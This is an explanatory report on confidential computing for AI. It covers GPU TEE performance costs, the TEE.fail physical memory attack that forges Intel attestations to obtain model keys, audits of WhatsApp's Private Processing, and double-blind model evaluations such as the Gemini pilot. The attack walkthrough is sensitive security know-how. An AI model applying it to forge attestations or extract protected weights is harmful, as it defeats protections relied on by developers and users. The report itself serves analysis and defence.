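When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs share it and exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. Khan and colleagues found that with encryption on, bandwidth fell by 10 to 18% and a small message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured a similar extra delay on Hopper, NVIDIA's previous generation, which does not encrypt NVLink traffic. They therefore attribute the delay to the GPU's security firmware, which has to set up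 each exchange, rather than to encryption. Their company, Tinfoil, runs AI models for customers inside TEEs.

Another drawback of Blackwell's stronger protection is that the GPUs have to add up their partial results themselves. In Hopper's confidential mode, the switch chip that connects the GPUs can do this, but Blackwell treats the switch as untrusted and sends it only encrypted data.

### The cost of one decoding step

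A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token takes a decoding step, in which the CPU launches a long series of kernels. In a synthetic test by Khan and colleagues, one step involved 181 launches, so the extra time for launches was

181 × 12 microseconds = 2,172 microseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds.

Confidential mode added 3.7 milliseconds and made the step 2.41 times as long. Launches account for about three-fifths of the added time. Encryption calculations are an unlikely cause of the remaining 1.5 milliseconds, because encryption software used only 0.5 to 2.1% of CPU time in a test with a real serving program. Waiting for the chosen token to return to the CPU took only about 5 microseconds in a smaller test. The remainder also largely disappeared once the CPU stopped launching kernels one by one, so it probably comes from the same back-and-forth between the CPU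 and GPU.

A CUDA graph records the whole series of kernels so that the GPU can replay it on a single command. Using one instead of launching each kernel individually cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Real serving programs gain less. The widely used vLLM breaks the recording at every attention layer, so it still sends about 185 commands per step. With a 9-billion-parameter model answering eight requests at once, confidential mode lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds and cut the server's output by a third. The added 2.28 milliseconds is close to the delay expected from 185 commands. Because this delay is fixed per step, it matters less when each step serves more requests, and the paper's estimate for typical production loads is a loss of about 15%.

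Confidential mode also leaves the GPU idle between steps. Normally the CPU prepares the next step while the last token is still being copied back from the GPU, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish. On the standard version of SGLang, another serving program, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 34 to 39% of its throughput (tokens per second). Moving the waiting to a separate thread freed the main program to prepare the next step, and time per token fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection.

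Yin and Wang tried a simpler remedy on a B300. They used one command-line option to turn off the vLLM feature meant to overlap the two tasks, which recovered 57% of the lost performance. With the feature off in both modes, protection reduced performance by only about 1%.

### Serving and training on up to eight GPUs

Khan and colleagues obtained these main results on the B200 server.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
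|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, patched software | Under 1% of throughput in the main test, 6.5% in the worst case |
| Serving on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% of throughput |
| Serving on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs | Steps 10 to 13% longer |
| Serving with standard, unpatched software | 30 to 40% of throughput |

Even a 40% loss is small next to the minutes per token that MPC can take.

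The figures for four and eight GPUs come from MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, handling 32 requests at once with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to about 14%. The model processes the whole prompt at once, and the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while it does. A longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. Four GPUs produced 94% as much output as eight, so a customer with this model would do better to split it across fewer GPUs.

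A hospital that uses the model to draft long letters might therefore lose very little. It would lose more if it used the model to extract brief findings from long patient records. In a separate four-GPU test with 256-token answers and less favourable settings, the loss was 9% for prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 14.5% for prompts of about 32,000.

NVIDIA's own tests agree fairly well with the figures for tuned software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but the results for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs range from a 1% to a 7.5% loss of throughput. Untuned software can lose much more. Verma and Drean ran a large model, Kimi K2.6, on eight B300s with ordinary vLLM, and the time between tokens more than doubled when the server had only one request to answer.

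There is more disagreement about training. In the B200 tests, protection lengthened each step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds for a conventional model with 41 billion parameters, and from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds for a model of similar size that activates only some of its weights for each token. At the same ratios, a month-long run on one server would take three or four days longer. The summary figure of 10 to 13% leaves out a third test, in which the 41-billion-parameter model was trained with less precise, 8-bit numbers and protection made each step 24% longer.

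Verma and Drean measured larger losses when they adjusted existing models, which is closer to what the hospital would do. Throughput fell by 21% when they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s. It fell by 30% when they trained only a small adapter, because an adapter reduces the arithmetic in each step but leaves much of the communication in place. The two teams used different models and training software, so their results don't establish which figure to expect in a new project.

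### The H100 under Intel TDX

In July 2026, Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, an advertising technology company owned by Mozilla, published *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They rented a single H100, a Hopper GPU, in Google's cloud and ran two models on it with and without protection. Protection increased the wait for the first token by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and by 27.8% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

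Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the difference by the throughput of the protected run. The Blackwell studies divide by the throughput of the ordinary run, so the figures are not directly comparable. Using the Blackwell method, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

A protected server can also reach its limit sooner. In the benchmark with the larger model, the protected server peaked at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, while the ordinary server kept improving until it reached 1.01 with 40 in progress. At 32 requests, the typical wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds on the protected server and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one. The difference shrank to about 10% once both servers were full. A hospital that simply bought a fifth more capacity to compensate could still have long queues at busy times if it had not tested where its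 own server reaches this limit.

These H100 losses fall between the results for tuned and untuned software on Blackwell. The comparison does not establish which generation loses less performance to protection, since the models and workloads differ and Wang and colleagues did no low-level profiling to find out what caused the loss. Verma and Drean found that protection tends to cause a larger relative slowdown on Blackwell, and so did Yin and Wang, who attribute this to faster GPUs shortening the arithmetic but leaving the delays on the links unchanged. If a step takes 20 milliseconds and protection adds 2, the step is 10% longer. On a GPU that does the same step in 10 milliseconds, the same delay adds 20%.

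### Start-up, clusters and engineering work

All these throughput figures are for servers that are already running. A protected server must first load the weights over the slow CPU–GPU link and pass attestation. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model on a B300 with vLLM's default loader. They cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that opens several encrypted channels in parallel and prepares them in advance. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds nothing to the time for individual answers, but does not say how long it takes. Under a policy like the Weight Custody Manifest's, the server would also have to renew its authorisation regularly, and none of the benchmarks includes that overhead.

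The largest gap in the benchmark is training across many machines, which Khan and colleagues did not measure. In an ordinary cluster, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly and send the contents to another server. According to Khan and colleagues, confidential mode blocks this, so data have to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and from there to the other GPU, crossing the slow encrypted link between CPU and GPU twice. Their 10 to 13% overhead applies to eight GPUs in one box and offers little guidance for a frontier training run on thousands.

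An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), estimated communication overhead by emulating confidential mode with software encryption. It then compared the emulation with a real H100 in confidential mode. Training times differed by an average of 1.3% for two language models and by up to 16% for image models. This comparison used only one GPU, so it could not confirm the estimates for traffic between GPUs.

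NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single protected rack. NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" at that scale but gives no measurements to support this. A standard called TDISP could help larger clusters by letting GPUs and network cards exchange data with protected memory directly. Khan and colleagues expect that data would then no longer have to pass through the bounce buffer, but their system lacked the necessary hardware and driver support.

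Speed tests don't measure how much customers sharing a multi-GPU server must trust its operator. On a shared B300 server, the operator runs the software that assigns each customer its GPUs and sets the routes between them. Yin and Wang found that a customer can check the state of its own GPUs and connections but can't obtain attestation for that software or for the routes.

Confidential mode also disables detailed GPU profiling and a common method of timing GPU work, because precise timings could leak information about protected data. Some serving programs use the same timings to choose the fastest version of each kernel, and without a patch they base that choice on useless numbers. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing as needing no code changes, and most programs will run without them, but Khan and colleagues needed patches to avoid losing 30 to 40% of throughput on a single GPU. None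 of the studies reports how many hours of work such patches take. In the hospital's case, the work would fall mainly to the model's developer, who has to approve each patched version anyway.

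## What physical access does to attestation: the TEE.fail attack

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix broke protections in current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Their attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server. On Intel machines, it let them forge the attestations that key brokers rely on.

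### Reading secrets from encrypted memory

A server keeps most of its working data on memory modules outside the processor. A TEE encrypts the data on its way to those modules, so anyone who taps the connection should not be able to read it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues tapped the connection with a device placed between a memory module and its slot. Earlier research had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand equipment. To their knowledge, nobody had attacked DDR5, the memory in current servers, in this way before.

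The attack exploits deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program stores "yes" or "no" at the same address every day, and the encryption turns "yes" into K7 and "no" into Q2. An observer can tell which days had the same answer, and learning one day's answer reveals all the others. The researchers watched an Intel processor use a signing key once and recovered the key by recognising repeated ciphertexts. An earlier Intel design for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that design's guarantees to protect up to a terabyte.

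Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also has to control the server's operating system. He writes that the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives a figure of about 15 minutes.

On a fully updated Intel server, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that Intel certifies for each processor. This key vouches for the keys that sign attestations, so they could create their own signing keys and attest to anything. According to the Ritual engineer, one forgery contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, they recovered an application's signing key from inside a protected virtual machine. This is a serious leak, but it does not let anyone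 forge AMD's attestations.

The TEE.fail researchers took a validly signed attestation from a GPU in a different computer, which was not running their workload, and presented it as their own alongside a forged Intel attestation. They did not extract a key from NVIDIA's GPUs. Two applications, one for programming notebooks and one for using a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

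A few weeks earlier, many of the same researchers had disclosed WireTap, a related attack on older DDR4 memory. It also recorded encrypted traffic, and obtained a signing key for SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs, in less than 45 minutes. Battering RAM, a separate group's attack on DDR4, interfered with the traffic instead. It made several memory addresses point to one physical location, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), which traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic encryption. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail had no known use outside the laboratory.

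### What a key broker would release

Suppose the hospital holds a model encrypted under the Weight Custody Manifest, and its engineers have extracted the certified key from an Intel processor. They could use ordinary software to forge an attestation containing the approved measurement from the manifest, the broker's fresh challenge and a transport key they had made themselves, then sign it with the extracted key.

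The broker's checks would all succeed, because the manifest is the real one, the challenge is new, the measurement is on the approved list, and the certificates lead back to Intel. Evidence from a GPU could come from another machine, as it did in the researchers' test, unless the broker can independently tie that GPU to the server. The broker would then encrypt the model key to the engineers' own transport key, and they could decrypt it because they hold the private half instead of a TEE.

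Splitting the key among three brokers would not help if all three accepted the same forged attestation. Hourly renewal would not help either, because the engineers could decrypt the weights within the first hour and keep them.

An attacker can steal the key from a server other than the hospital's, a problem Keysight (2025) calls "Break Once, Run Everywhere". Each processor has its own key, so a leak exposes only one processor's identity, but a verifier cannot tell that an attestation came from a stolen key. If a broker accepts any up-to-date Intel server, an attacker who has the encrypted file can buy one, extract its key and present its attestation.

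Replacing Intel's attestation system would not stop every attack. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and read a node's private key from protected memory without using a forged attestation. An attacker might similarly try to read the model key or the transport key while an approved program is using it.

### Consequences for the four adversaries

| Adversary | Assurance that fails | Assurance that survives |
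|---|---|---|
| Curious cloud operator | Secrecy from employees who can open a server unnoticed | Much of the protection against administrators who use only software |
| Dishonest customer | Secrecy of weights on a server in the customer's building | Secrecy of weights on the developer's servers, where the customer can only send queries |
| Dishonest developer | Attestations from the developer's own machines about which model ran | Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, which need no trusted chip |
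| State | Key release to any server the state can reach | MPC and HE, unless the state obtains the keys or the weights elsewhere |

A dishonest developer could also exploit the attack, although most discussion of it concerns stolen secrets. With one extracted key, the developer could tell the hospital that the audited model had produced a diagnosis when a cheaper model had. The developer could not alter the hash it had already published for the audited model, but the hospital would no longer have evidence that the model with that hash produced the diagnosis.

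The distinction between physical and software attacks by a cloud operator has become less reliable. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. The derivation also uses the chip's firmware version numbers, so someone with the secret could presumably compute the key for fully patched firmware while running an older, vulnerable version. Brokers can refuse Milan processors, which date from 2021, but this excludes customers who still use them. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) examine a different weakness, in which an operator can learn about the Intel virtual machines it hosts through the physical hardware it shares with them.

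### The vendors' position and the owner of the building

Despite the research, Intel still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, according to its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). The announcement lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms. AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope and plans no mitigation, according to The Hacker News. Intel told the researchers that it could not fix the encryption with a microcode update, the usual way to fix a processor after sale. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* still described a redesign of the processor's encryption engine as the necessary remedy.

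The vendors' position makes sense for a large cloud company. An outsider would have to get past guards and biometric locks, attach a device to a running server and retrieve the data, and an insider would risk being seen. The Ritual engineer calls such an attack "loud" for this reason.

These obstacles disappear when the server is in the hospital's own building. The hospital employs the guards, its engineers may already control the operating system, and they can take a server offline for an afternoon without objection. The vendors' threat models exclude the attack that a dishonest on-premises customer is best placed to carry out. OPAQUE's promise to protect the model from the customer therefore depends on the customer not trying this attack, at least on the affected Intel servers. The researchers did not test the Nitro hardware in AWS's AI Factories, so their results do not show that Claude's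 weights are exposed there.

WhatsApp has a similar problem with the roles reversed. Its Private Processing system runs AI features, such as message summaries, inside TEEs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, promises that it cannot read the messages, but it also controls the buildings that house the servers. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, counts malicious insiders among the threats and describes physical security controls against them. Those controls can restrain a rogue employee, but users still have to trust Meta as a company not to attack its own servers.

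The owner of a building may also be able to attack the GPUs inside it, since the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its NVLink traffic. For protection, Meta relies partly on the speed and tight packaging of these parts, and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping NVLink. These are real obstacles today, but attacks on server memory were also usually dismissed as too expensive and difficult before their cost fell from $170,000 to under $1,000.

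### Tying an attestation to a place

An ordinary attestation identifies the software and the type of processor, but not where the processor is. Before TEE.fail, some blockchain networks admitted any computer that could produce a valid attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response to the attack either already had other admission controls or added them.

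*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding evidence from the data centre. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what the machine loads at start-up. In the proposed design, the cloud company certifies its TPMs, and a verifier compares the TPM's record with the processor's attestation. The attestation can also include a fingerprint of the TPM's key, which stops a dishonest operator from pairing the attestation with a TPM in another building. Rezabek and colleagues built a version on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. Their security argument assumes that the attacker cannot forge the processor's signature, so a verifier would still need a way to exclude processors whose keys have leaked.

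An allowlist of individual processors does this more directly. If the broker accepts only 40 processors that the developer has approved, a key extracted from any other processor is useless. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements could make such lists easier to manage. A server's owner, or someone acting for the owner, signs a statement that a processor with a certain identity belongs to that owner, and the verifier checks for the same identity in the attestation. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July draft, defines the format. The draft recommends short validity periods, but Intel's tool defaults to five years, and the format has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement.

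A server may not stay in the same place for five years. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) warn in *Mind the Gap* that a corrupt data-centre operator could remove an endorsed server, which would still pass verification until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its records.

These schemes all assume that the data centre's owner can be trusted. They suit a developer that wants its weights to run only at Google or Microsoft, but running them there would bring back the problem of the hospital's records leaving the hospital. If the hospital endorses its own server, the developer learns that the machine belongs to the party it is guarding against. In an AI Factory, an endorsement could truthfully name AWS as the owner even though the server was on the customer's premises.

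Physical inspection is the remaining way to check a customer's site. An alliance that also uses the name Proof of Cloud has human witnesses confirm that particular processors are under a provider's control. According to the Ritual engineer, this was the only part of its scheme in operation, and checking processors one by one does not scale. A developer with a few valuable customers could still inspect their processors this way, and could add seals and cameras. But an inspector sees the server only on the day of the visit, and may find a broken seal only after the weights have been copied. Cameras that alert the developer immediately would be more useful if the broker could withhold the key until someone had investigated, though they would not protect a key already in use.

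### Revocation, several vendors and open designs

Revocation works only after someone discovers that a key has leaked, and a thief who uses a forged attestation just once, to obtain one model key, may leave no evidence. An Intel server's owner can reset the server's identity, which makes endorsements of the old identity useless, but the same attack would work on the new one.

Requiring signatures from several chip makers makes forgery harder only if the signatures must come from the same machine. TEE.fail's borrowed GPU evidence passed because the check did not confirm that it came from the same machine as the other signatures. Using chips from more vendors also helps much less with secrecy than with correctness. When ten servers with different chips run the same calculation, one uncompromised server is enough to expose a false result, but if they all hold readable weights, a thief has to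 break into only one. Splitting the weights among the servers with MPC would avoid this, but with the slowdown described earlier.

Customers cannot inspect most of what they trust inside a chip, a problem that open hardware designs address. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers this the biggest problem with TEEs. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some of this work has reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. A published design lets outsiders look for flaws, but they also need to know that the factory built the chip to that design. Openness would not have prevented TEE.fail, since researchers found the weakness in a closed design and an open one could include the same design compromise.

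The vendors' keys could be used to forge attestations, and they are harder to audit than the chip designs. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of the processors they sell, which a government could then demand under a secret order, but calls this speculative. Researchers are working on chips that derive their keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon, so the manufacturer never has to install or store them. One such project has a four-year programme, and a complete open TEE is further away.

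### What a correct measurement can miss

Even with perfect hardware, a measurement covers only what its designers chose to include. The security company Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's Private Processing before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several that would have let someone read messages while the attestation remained valid.

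In one case, the system loaded a configuration file after the hardware had taken its measurement, so a Meta insider could have added a setting that made the system run extra code, for example to copy every message to another server. The measurement also left out the tables that tell an operating system which devices a machine has. Whoever controlled the host could have used these tables to describe a fake device with access to protected memory. Meta now restricts what the configuration file can contain, and a new start-up program checks the tables so that any tampering changes the measurement.

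WhatsApp's software made two other mistakes in how it checked attestations. It relied on the firmware's own report of its security updates instead of checking AMD's signed certificate, so old, compromised firmware could have passed as new. The attestations also contained no fresh random value from the user's phone, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have replayed its attestation from a fake server indefinitely. The Weight Custody Manifest's challenge prevents such replays.

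Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four before the launch. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), the full audit report, also found that the attestation did not prove that a server belonged to Meta. Meta responded by publishing the identities of its authorised servers in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare. The log is a working allowlist, although Meta decides which servers go on it.

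The same report found that outsiders could not rebuild the system's software images, which they would need to do to match source code to a measurement. Meta gives eligible researchers the finished programs, which take more effort to examine than source code. It keeps the models and their standing instructions private.

A program can be unsafe even if its measurement is complete and outsiders can rebuild it. Gloria Z observes that if the approved code sends data to another server, confidentiality is lost even though nobody has broken the encryption. Private Processing has a mild, openly documented example. When a question needs current information, the model can write up to five web searches of at most 100 characters each. The TEE sends them unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass them to a search company. Users can read these searches afterwards and can turn the feature off. A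 valid attestation confirms that the program with this feature is running, but a person has to decide whether sending up to 500 characters drawn from a private conversation is too much.

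## Testing a private model on private questions: the 2026 Gemini pilot

Users of WhatsApp's Private Processing have to accept the program Meta wrote. Two organisations testing a model can instead read the program first, agree on what it may output, and withhold their secrets until a TEE attests that it is running that program. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four outside organisations announced that they had tested a Gemini model in roughly this way.

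The hospital could use such an arrangement. Suppose it has written 500 difficult cases to test whether the developer's model gives dangerous advice. If it sends them through the developer's ordinary interface, they may end up in the training data for the next model, which could then score well because it was trained on the test cases. If the developer instead gives the hospital the model's weights, the cases stay secret but the hospital can copy the weights.

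Test questions often leak into training data, sometimes by accident. The pilot's technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), cites research by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to log an evaluator's questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that such safeguards have long kept outside tests confidential, but an evaluator cannot check whether a developer has kept its promise. Developers are even less willing to hand over weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's readable weights to protect a benchmark.

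A double-blind evaluation is meant to allow only one agreed program to run on one model and one set of questions, and to let that program send only one agreed output to named recipients. The evaluator never reads or copies the weights, and the developer never reads the questions or trains on them.

### How the pilot worked

Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, and two organisations evaluated it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, a non-profit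 software developer, provided PySyft, an open-source program that lets organisations submit, approve and run code on assets they cannot see.

The procedure has six steps.

1. One party rents a protected server and starts it. That party can switch the server off, but has no other special power over it.
2. Both parties request an attestation and compare the measurements with the ones they expect.
3. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the questions. These are fabricated but have the right format, so each party can write code that will work with the other's asset.
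4. Each party uploads its code and its weights or questions through an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The program runs the model on the questions inside the TEE and sends the result to the agreed recipients. The server then shuts down.

The pilot ran on a server in Google's cloud, with one H100 GPU and a processor protected by Intel TDX. AVERI encrypted its questions beforehand, and its staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, and the evaluators did not see the weights.

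Trask and colleagues publish no scores and do not say how many questions the evaluators asked. They work for the five organisations involved, so their report is the participants' own account. The pilot is good evidence that organisations with real secrets can complete the procedure, but outsiders can't learn from it how safe Gemini is.

### Reviewing code that contains secrets

The code review in step 5 is difficult because the code that runs a model and an evaluator's scoring method may both be trade secrets. But if AVERI approved code it had not read, that code might send the questions to Google.

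PySyft's developers propose that each party hide the secret parts of its code and accept limits on what those parts can do. Neural network code is built from elementary operations in public libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data over a network. The other party reads the rest of the code.

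The output of an evaluator's hidden code must also be kept small, because it leaves the TEE and a dishonest evaluator could write a scoring program that copies pieces of the weights into the "score". A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than 7 bits of information, whereas 1,000 written answers of 2 kilobytes each could carry 2 megabytes. Two megabytes is a tiny fraction of a large model, but the leaked data would add up over repeated evaluations.

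The Gemini pilot fell short of this design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge.

| Safeguard | Design | Gemini pilot |
|---|---|---|
| The model's code | The evaluator reads it, or a tool checks the hidden parts | Neither covered all of Gemini's code, because replacing its proprietary components would have taken too much work |
| System software | Anyone can rebuild it from source and get the same measurement | The source and expected measurements are public, but outsiders cannot reproduce individual builds, which require private signing keys |
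| Attestation | Each party verifies it independently | Google's services sign and verify it |

AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. For that code, it had to rely on Google and on whatever limits the TEE placed on outgoing traffic. Trask and colleagues do not detail those limits for the pilot.

The security argument depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, so AVERI was hiding its questions from the company that ran the server. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, but TEE.fail shows that this claim is too strong. Nothing suggests that Google tried this, and Google would risk a great deal by doing so just to read some test questions. The pilot's protection is more convincing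 against accidental leaks into training data than against a determined effort by Google to read the questions.

### The 2024 trial with Anthropic

OpenMined had tried an earlier version of the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's 2026 account, both the model and the questions in that trial were public. The model was GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, and the questions came from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used only five rows of the dataset. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* described the work as a trial on frontier models in which "the AI model weights remained private to Anthropic", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that it had protected the weights of a Claude model.

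The trial was stricter than the Gemini pilot in one respect, because neither Anthropic nor the institute controlled the machine or the verification. The TEE ran in Microsoft's cloud, on an AMD processor and an H100, and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestations. However, the researcher who wrote the test could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real evaluation.

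In the trial, preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the assets, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the rest proposing, reading and approving the computation, even though the test was tiny and no real secrets were at stake.

Legal agreements and code review were again the main bottleneck in 2026. Participants in the 2024 trial had asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser, which the Gemini team still describes as a long-term goal. Such an icon could save evaluators from comparing hashes, but someone would still have to decide whether a test program was acceptable.

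### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

Even a flawless test applies only to the weights that entered the TEE. Google could have supplied a more cautious version of Gemini than the one it sells, and Trask and colleagues describe no check that would have revealed this. The product's name is not enough to identify the version, because Google can use the same name for different versions. Google's *Continuing to bring you our latest models* announced an improved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite under the existing name, and the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) notes that the card may change when Google revises the model.

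*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-stage protocol that makes this link. Each stage runs inside a TEE.

1. **Preparation.** If the full model is too large for the audit, the developer loads it into a TEE, which produces a compressed version. The TEE attests to the hashes of both, as evidence that one came from the other.
2. **Audit.** The developer loads the model and the auditor loads the test code and questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes an attestation in a public log. This links the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to a single result.
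3. **Use.** The developer loads its model into a TEE that serves customers. That TEE compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they do not match. Each customer receives an attestation linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

If a patient later sued over a diagnosis, the hospital could use the last attestation to show that the audited model had produced it.

The link is weaker when the audit uses a compressed model and customers use the full one. The attestation shows where the compressed version came from, but not that it behaves like the full one. In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, a version of Llama 3.1 compressed to 4 bits per weight answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version. Some of this gap may exist because the two versions could process different amounts of text at once. An audit of a compressed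 model could still miss a dangerous ability in the full one.

A deployed product also includes standing instructions, safety filters and tools such as web search. If the hash covers only the weights, the developer can remove a filter after the audit and the hash will still match. If it covers the whole product, every small update needs a new audit unless there is a rule for deciding which changes are harmless.

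The third stage requires the developer to serve customers from TEEs, which Google might not want to do for a whole product. As an easier check, the evaluator could send the same non-secret questions to the tested model and the public service. Consistent differences in the answers would suggest that the models were different. Similar answers would be weaker evidence that they were the same, because the developer might have changed the model's behaviour only on other subjects.

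### What the Attestable Audits prototype cost

The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four processor cores, unprotected | 2.04 | $2.61 |
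| NVIDIA L40S GPU, unprotected | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the test in the TEE reduced speed by only 10% but made it 2.2 times as expensive, mainly because the TEE needed a larger machine. Running it without a GPU raised the cost much more. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times relative to a GPU, but their prices show that this figure is for the CPU without the TEE. With the TEE, the test cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. At these speeds, 500 answers of 100 tokens would take seven and a half hours in the TEE and about four minutes on the GPU.

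The Gemini pilot avoided most of this overhead by using a protected H100. Trask and colleagues put the H100's overhead below 5%, a figure they took from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measuring it in the pilot. Anonym's H100 tests found higher overhead, but even that would be tolerable for an occasional safety test.

### What scores and transcripts reveal

A developer can tune a model to a secret test without seeing the questions if it learns the scores and can try again. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and then published the best one. If 27 equally good variants would each pass 90% of questions in the long run, chance alone would typically shift each score on a 500-question test by about 1.3 percentage points. If these errors were independent, the best of the 27 scores would be nearly 93%. The agreement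 therefore has to limit the number of runs as well as what each run outputs.

Repeated runs can also reveal what the questions are about. A developer could submit a second version of its model that refuses any question about nerve agents but is otherwise identical. The change in the score would show how many such questions the first version had answered unsafely.

The evaluator learns much more if it receives the model's answers. In Trask and colleagues' general diagram, the evaluator receives only aggregate figures, but AVERI received the answers because its own staff judged them. A person reading the answers can catch mistakes that an automatic judge would miss. The answers also give the evaluator some material for distillation, though a few hundred would be of little use. If Gemini complied with a request about weapons, AVERI would have to guard the answer as carefully as the question.

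Because AVERI judged the answers outside the TEE, no attestation covers the final score, and outsiders would have to trust AVERI's judgement and arithmetic. AILuminate normally uses specialised models to decide which answers break its rules, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. Running those models inside the TEE would let an attestation cover the score, though the score would still include any mistakes they made. Zero-knowledge proofs could verify the score without trusted hardware, but much more slowly.

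### Conversations, tools and internal access

A fixed list of questions is the easiest evaluation to run in a TEE, because both parties can approve the whole program in advance. Many safety testers choose each question after reading the previous answer, so they would need an open session with agreed limits on its length and on who sees the text. The hardware allows this, but the developer would have to stop monitoring a tester who was looking for dangerous answers.

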